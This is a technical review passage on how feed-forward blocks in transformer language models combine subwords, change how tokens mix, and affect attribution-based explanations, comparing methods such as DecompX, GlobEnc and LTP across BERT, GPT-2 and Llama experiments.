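The earliest evidence came from individual neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found feed-forward neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when the tokenizer had split it in two, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to compound words. A neuron that responds to a combination could strengthen one piece's contribution when the other is present, but its response doesn't establish that the model relies on the neuron.

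In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing feed-forward outputs from Llama 2. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for layers where the feed-forward output at the last piece resembled the embedding of the whole word. When they removed the output in those layers, about 5% of the total, the share of words they could recover from the model's vectors fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

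This test is partly circular, since they removed the outputs that already pointed towards the word they were trying to recover. A second experiment is more convincing because it measured the model's answers. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked for the capital, Llama 2 was right 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

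The copying experiments in Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* also included pairs of words that share their second piece and differ in the first. The table shows how much of the gap between failed and successful assembly each copy closed. The figures are for Llama 2's second layer, which the paper calls layer 1 because it counts from zero, except where the table gives another layer:

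| Example pair | Piece that differs | Copying attention's output | Copying the feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | First | 53% | At most 28%, in the third layer |
| "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | Second | 1% | 53% |

The upper row shows that attention delivers the information about the first piece. The feed-forward network's 53% in the lower row may overstate how much it combines the two pieces, because its output also contains information about the second piece alone. Copying the output from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, so the effect isn't a general consequence of copying. A stricter control would copy from a word with the same second piece but a different first piece.

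Busigin and Pinter also scaled the feed-forward output gradually instead of copying it. As they reduced the output to zero, the similarity between the split word's vector and the vector of the same word as a single token fell from 0.95 to 0.78, without a sudden drop. They see this as evidence against the account that the network looks up a stored word. The result fits better with a network that stretches some directions more than others, although the experiment didn't measure any token's share.

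The same two stages appeared in all 12 models they tested, but over different numbers of layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, did most of the merging within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. BERT also learns absolute positions, so if the pattern carries over, we would expect merging to take up a large part of its 12 layers. That is compatible with the norm-based finding that pieces of one word gain more than matched pairs in layers 3 to 7 and 9 to 11. However, none of the 12 models was a masked model, and the experiments cover only words that also exist as a single token, which excludes words that BERT always splits, such as "fortnight".

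Attention itself also favours related subwords, which complicates the interpretation of this effect. Kamoda and colleagues used only GPT-2's weights to split its first-layer attention scores into terms for the tokens and terms for their positions. The position terms favour nearby tokens. The term that compares the two tokens favours pairs that belong together, such as "tarian" with "Liber" and "Jackson" with "Peter". In the best of the 12 heads, this term separated two-token combinations from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four heads scored below 0.5.

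Kamoda and colleagues' result supports the earlier suspicion that attention accounts for some of the high FF-amp scores of word pieces and names. They studied GPT-2, but their method could help check this in BERT, which also adds token and position embeddings at the input.

### How far the feed-forward computation depends on context

A feed-forward network could change the mix of tokens by applying the same stretching everywhere or by responding to the particular phrase. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this question, all of them using left-to-right models.

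Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced the feed-forward network in one layer at a time with the fixed linear map that fitted it best. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 1.6% and 12.3% in every layer except the first, where the increase was far larger. In most of the middle layers, the increase was below 3.5%. Perplexity rose more in Pythia, another family of models. Replacing the network in the first layer of its 2.8-billion-parameter version raised perplexity by 513%.

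A fixed linear map can still change context mixing, so the small drop in GPT-2's prediction performance isn't evidence against the effect. It suggests that much of what the network does for prediction is the same in every sentence. Mickus and colleagues found that fixed maps left much of the variance in BERT's feed-forward outputs unexplained. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because the two studies measure different things, and a large part of an output can vary with context but have little influence on the model's predictions.

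The nonlinear part also matters much more at a small number of positions than the average suggests. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the prediction loss by only 0.003 at the median position, but by at least 0.45 at the worst 5% of positions. If the network strengthens particular phrases through its response to context, the effect could be concentrated in a few places and barely show up in a map change averaged over whole passages.

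Balogh concludes that context, not the token's identity, determines where the nonlinearity is needed. The best evidence is that tokens that needed it in one set of Wikipedia articles did not reliably need it in another, with a correlation of only 0.04. The direct comparison is less persuasive. In the last layer, a classifier given only the contextual part of the vector predicted the need with an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.567 for one given only the token's embedding. The type of token predicted it about as well as context did, with an AUROC of 0.607.

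*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) also found that the feed-forward network's effect varies between positions in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. It grouped positions by how many of seven selected neurons agreed, then compared the model's predictions with and without the network. The network changed the predicted distribution most where none agreed, but raised the probability of the correct next token there by a factor of only 1.15. Its output was slightly harmful where the neurons agreed. These are effects on the prediction, which can change even if every token's share stays the same.

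In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports that a fixed linear map of the incoming vector accounts for three quarters of what a layer adds. The study's main model has GPT-2's architecture without biases. The figure combines attention and the feed-forward network, so we can't use it to work out how much of the feed-forward network's own output a fixed linear map accounts for.

Oskin's results on cancellation are more relevant to the problem with length. Oskin divides a prediction among feed-forward neurons and attention channels instead of input tokens. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A single prediction seemed to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when only the sizes of contributions were counted, but on dozens when their signs were included. In the main model,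 eight components still produced the same token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero.

A map of vector lengths similarly ignores signs, so it may show influence from far more tokens than affect the result. But the comparison is only an analogy until someone measures how much the tokens' contributions cancel inside BERT's feed-forward networks.

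## When an explanation based on attention may leave the feed-forward block out

Contribution maps describe how tokens mix within one layer, but many people look at attention to learn which input words led a model to its answer. A change that the feed-forward block makes in one layer could fade before the last layer, or it could alter which words seem responsible. Researchers have tested this by computing explanations with and without the block and checking which ones pick out the words the model needs.

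### Masking the top-ranked words

In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues made this comparison with DecompX, which traces each input token's contribution through every layer and the classifier that produces the answer. They tested it on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned (trained further) for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging how two sentences relate (MNLI), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain).

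To score an explanation, they replaced the top-ranked $K$% of tokens with mask tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

$$\operatorname{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(K)})\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ texts, $\tilde x_i^{(K)}$ is the same text after masking, and $\hat y$ is the model's answer for the full text. A larger fall means that the explanation found tokens the model relied on. The researchers masked tokens instead of deleting them because masked sentences resemble BERT's training data. These are the scores for BERT-base, averaged over different values of $K$:

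| Method | Includes the network | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | No | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the network added | Yes | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | No | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the network | No | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX | Yes | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

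Including the feed-forward network improved GlobEnc on every task and DecompX on three. On QNLI, it made almost no difference to DecompX by one measure and made it slightly worse by another. Masking the tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered BERT's accuracy less with the network included (to 57.5%) than without it (to 56.0%).

In a third test, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked tokens are enough to do the task. They trained new BERT models on only the top 20% of tokens, or 40% for tasks with two sentences. Adding the feed-forward network to GlobEnc raised these models' scores on all four tasks, by 1.0 to 6.7 points.

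Other choices matter at least as much as whether to include the feed-forward networks. Even without them, DecompX did better than every other method in the table, including integrated gradients, which cover the whole model. On all four tasks, leaving out the final classifier worsened DecompX's results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks. On SST-2, its score fell to 0.288 without the classifier.

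Modarressi and colleagues credit much of DecompX's advantage to keeping whole vectors from layer to layer, whereas GlobEnc reduces each layer to a table of lengths and multiplies the tables. In the fairest comparison, DecompX without the classifier does better than GlobEnc with the feed-forward network on three tasks but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326), so keeping whole vectors doesn't always help on its own.

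### Changed shares and changed directions

The gains for GlobEnc and DecompX measure different effects of the feed-forward network. GlobEnc keeps only the length of each token's contribution, so adding the network can change only the sizes of those contributions. This is the effect on context mixing that FF-amp scores describe, and it raised GlobEnc's score by between 0.005 and 0.035. DecompX also keeps the direction of each contribution, which determines how the contribution affects the classifier. Adding the network raised DecompX's score by up to 0.133.

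This suggests that the feed-forward block matters to an explanation mainly because it changes the direction of the tokens' contributions, and less because it reweights them. The evidence is indirect, since multiplying tables of lengths loses information and could hide part of the benefit of reweighting.

We can compare methods within a column of the table, but not the sizes of gains between tasks. Each of the four tasks has its own fine-tuned model, and *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that comparing AOPC scores across models is invalid because the highest and lowest possible scores vary between models and between texts. A gain of 0.133 on SST-2 and 0.066 on HateXplain therefore doesn't mean that the feed-forward block matters twice as much for film reviews.

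*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) separately tested explanation methods, using scores adjusted for each model's range, and found that DecompX and ALTI performed best. ALTI covers only the attention block, so a method can do well without accounting for the feed-forward network.

Including the feed-forward block does not guarantee a good result either. Value Zeroing runs the whole layer, but when Modarressi and colleagues combined its scores over all the layers of RoBERTa-base, it did poorly on SST-2 and MNLI. They concede that differences in configuration may have contributed. They also object to the blank-out test that had favoured Value Zeroing, because it removes one word at a time. If either adjective is removed from "The movie was great and amusing", the other still expresses the sentiment, so both can appear unimportant.

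### GlobEnc's earlier results

GlobEnc had looked much stronger in 2022, when Modarressi and colleagues compared its rankings with gradient × input scores. The rank correlations were all above 0.7 for BERT-base, 0.76 to 0.83 for BERT-large, and 0.47 to 0.68 for ELECTRA. Raw attention weights, multiplied across the layers of BERT-base in the same way, had correlations of only −0.11 to 0.12.

GlobEnc's rankings correlate closely with those from gradient × input, but this is weak evidence that an explanation can leave out the feed-forward network, because gradient × input is poor at identifying the words BERT needs. In the later masking test on SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.310, about the same as GlobEnc's 0.307.

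### Which context words drive the next word

For models that generate text, Oh and Schuler traced each context token's contribution through all the attention and feed-forward layers to the next-word prediction. They used OPT-125M, whose activation function is ReLU, so the choice between the tangent rule and integrated gradients doesn't affect the results.

Their measure of importance is the drop in the next word's log probability when they subtract one token's part from the scores for all possible next words:

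$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w_{i+1} \mid w_{1..i}) - \log_2 P(w_{i+1} \mid w_{1..i \setminus \{k\}})$$

They don't run the model again without token $k$, so the attention weights and the activation slopes stay as they were.

For 162,882 predicted words, Oh and Schuler took the most important context word and tested what predicted its importance. They added one property at a time to a regression, starting with the one that improved the fit most:

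| Relation between the context word and the predicted word | Improvement in log-likelihood | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to occur next to each other (PMI) | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| Tend to occur in the same documents (PMI) | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Linked by grammar | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Refer to the same thing | 26 | 0.12 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on words that often occur together, such as "wedding" and "groom". The order in which they added the properties exaggerates the gap between association and grammar, because each new property can only improve on what the earlier ones explain. The coefficients, which they scaled to be comparable, are not much smaller for grammatical links.

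The most important context words matched grammatical partners in 56% of cases, compared with 29% for words picked at random from the sentence. The match rate was highest for adjectives with their nouns (83%) and for compounds (80%), and the words in these pairs are also strongly associated. Direct objects were an exception, matching in 70% of cases despite a fairly weak association with their verbs.

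When a word referred back to something, the most important context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing in 61% of cases for singular proper nouns, but only 27% for personal pronouns. Choosing the most recent word of the same type would have found an earlier mention for 37% of the pronouns. The rate was higher for proper nouns largely because texts repeat them word for word.

Compounds and repeated words also appear among the pairs that BERT's feed-forward networks strengthen most. But Oh and Schuler measured the whole model and did not repeat the analysis without the feed-forward networks, so their results don't show which component is responsible. Their importance scores also correlated only weakly with attention weights. This counts against reading the weights as explanations, but the feed-forward networks may not be the cause, because the weights also leave out the value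 vectors and the later layers.

### Comparisons on newer models

The comparison in Arras and colleagues comes closer to isolating the feed-forward network. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a prediction score into what each attention block and each feed-forward network adds. It traces the attention part back to input tokens, but leaves the feed-forward part with the layer that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces both. In the version below, it treats attention weights as fixed, as ALTI-Logit does. The percentages show how often a verb's subject was among the two top-ranked tokens:

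| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 75% |

Tracing credit through the network helped only on the largest Llama model. The two methods also measure contributions differently, so even this improvement may not come from the network. Letting LRP assign credit to the attention weights raised its score to about 88% on both Llama models, a larger change than any difference between the two columns. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, because BERT's normalization comes after each sublayer.

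In March 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its own method, LTP, starts from the predicted word and works backwards to a score for each input token. The test replaced token embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the right answer, once with only the top-ranked tokens left and once with only those tokens removed. The score is the first result minus the second, in percentage points:

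| Method | Includes the network | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention weights | No | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | Yes | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | Yes | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The best method, LTP, includes the feed-forward network, but plain attention weights did better than two other methods that also include it. DePass did worse than chance on film reviews, where the model gave the right answer a higher probability without the tokens DePass ranked highest than with only those tokens. LTP also traces credit through the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, so its lead can't be attributed to including the feed-forward network alone.

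The ranking of DePass and attention depends on the experiment. Hong and colleagues used the same collection of factual sentences with Llama-2-13B and found that removing DePass's top tokens did more damage than removing those chosen by attention, whereas in the 2026 test it did less. Besides the different models, the form of the scores may contribute to the difference. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the scale of a method's scores and the number of tokens they cover can affect such tests.

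A method that includes the feed-forward network does better in current comparisons, but they don't show that the network is the reason. The BERT experiments added or removed only that network, and no one seems to have published such a test on a recent gated model.

### The case for stopping at attention

The main argument for leaving the block out is that its effects on the map largely cancel out. By the end of a BERT-base layer, the map's order is almost the same as it was after the first residual connection, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The effects also cancel in the layers where the feed-forward network changes the map most. In their preprint, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the maps before and after the network had a correlation of only 0.40 in layer 10 and 0.50 in layer 11, but the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.94 without the 1% of coordinates that the next normalization shrinks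 most.

The faithfulness tests give this argument some support. GlobEnc gained little from including the feed-forward block's effect on the shares, and DecompX gained nothing on QNLI. Attention weights also take little extra computation, since the model already produces them, and results on Llama-3.1 show that they can be a reasonable first guide to the important words.

### The case against

Particular pairs can change even when the correlation is high. When the analysis includes every step after the first residual connection, Kobayashi and colleagues' lists of the pairs that gained most still contain related words, such as "cell" and "phones", "charged" and "with", and "her" and "teacher". These are selected examples with no comparison group, but they show that cancellation is incomplete for some pairs.

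Small changes could also build up. If two tokens started with equal shares and each of 12 layers made one token's contribution 5% longer relative to the other's, their shares would end at 64% and 36%. But this requires every layer to favour the same token, and the kinds of pair that BERT's feed-forward networks strengthen seem to change with depth.

Research on how token vectors move over many layers is of limited use here. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that the stronger the feed-forward layer is, the more it determines where the tokens' vectors converge. It then compares the strength of these layers in trained language models with a theoretical threshold above which they dominate attention. The paper calls this comparison preliminary, and the position of a token's vector doesn't show which other tokens contributed to it.

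The strongest argument against stopping at attention is that a feed-forward block can change the direction of a token's contribution without changing its length. Suppose a classifier uses only the second coordinate of a vector, to which token A contributes $(4, 0)$ and token B contributes $(0, 1)$. A has 80% of the total length but no effect on the answer. If a feed-forward block turns A's contribution into $(0, 4)$ and leaves B's unchanged, A now supplies 80% of what the classifier uses, but a map of lengths would be the same as before.

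The correlation of 0.99 doesn't resolve this objection, because it is based only on lengths. In the DecompX experiments, which take direction into account, leaving out the feed-forward block made explanations worse on three of four tasks. This result is more relevant to explaining a model's answer than the cancellation within a layer.

### Which questions require the feed-forward block

| Question | Include the block? | Likely error without it |
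|---|---|---|
| What does a head attend to? | No. The head computes its weights before the block runs. | None in the weights, but they don't show how much each token contributes to the output. |
| Which tokens does a layer mix? | Yes for particular pairs. For the overall ranking in BERT, attention vectors with the first residual connection are a close substitute. | The shares of related tokens, such as parts of a name, may be wrong. |
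| How do subwords become words? | Yes. | The analysis shows attention delivering the pieces but misses much of the step that combines them. |
| Which input words drove a prediction? | Yes, together with the final classifier or output layer. | The explanation may rank the wrong words highest, although the size of the error depends on the task and the method. |
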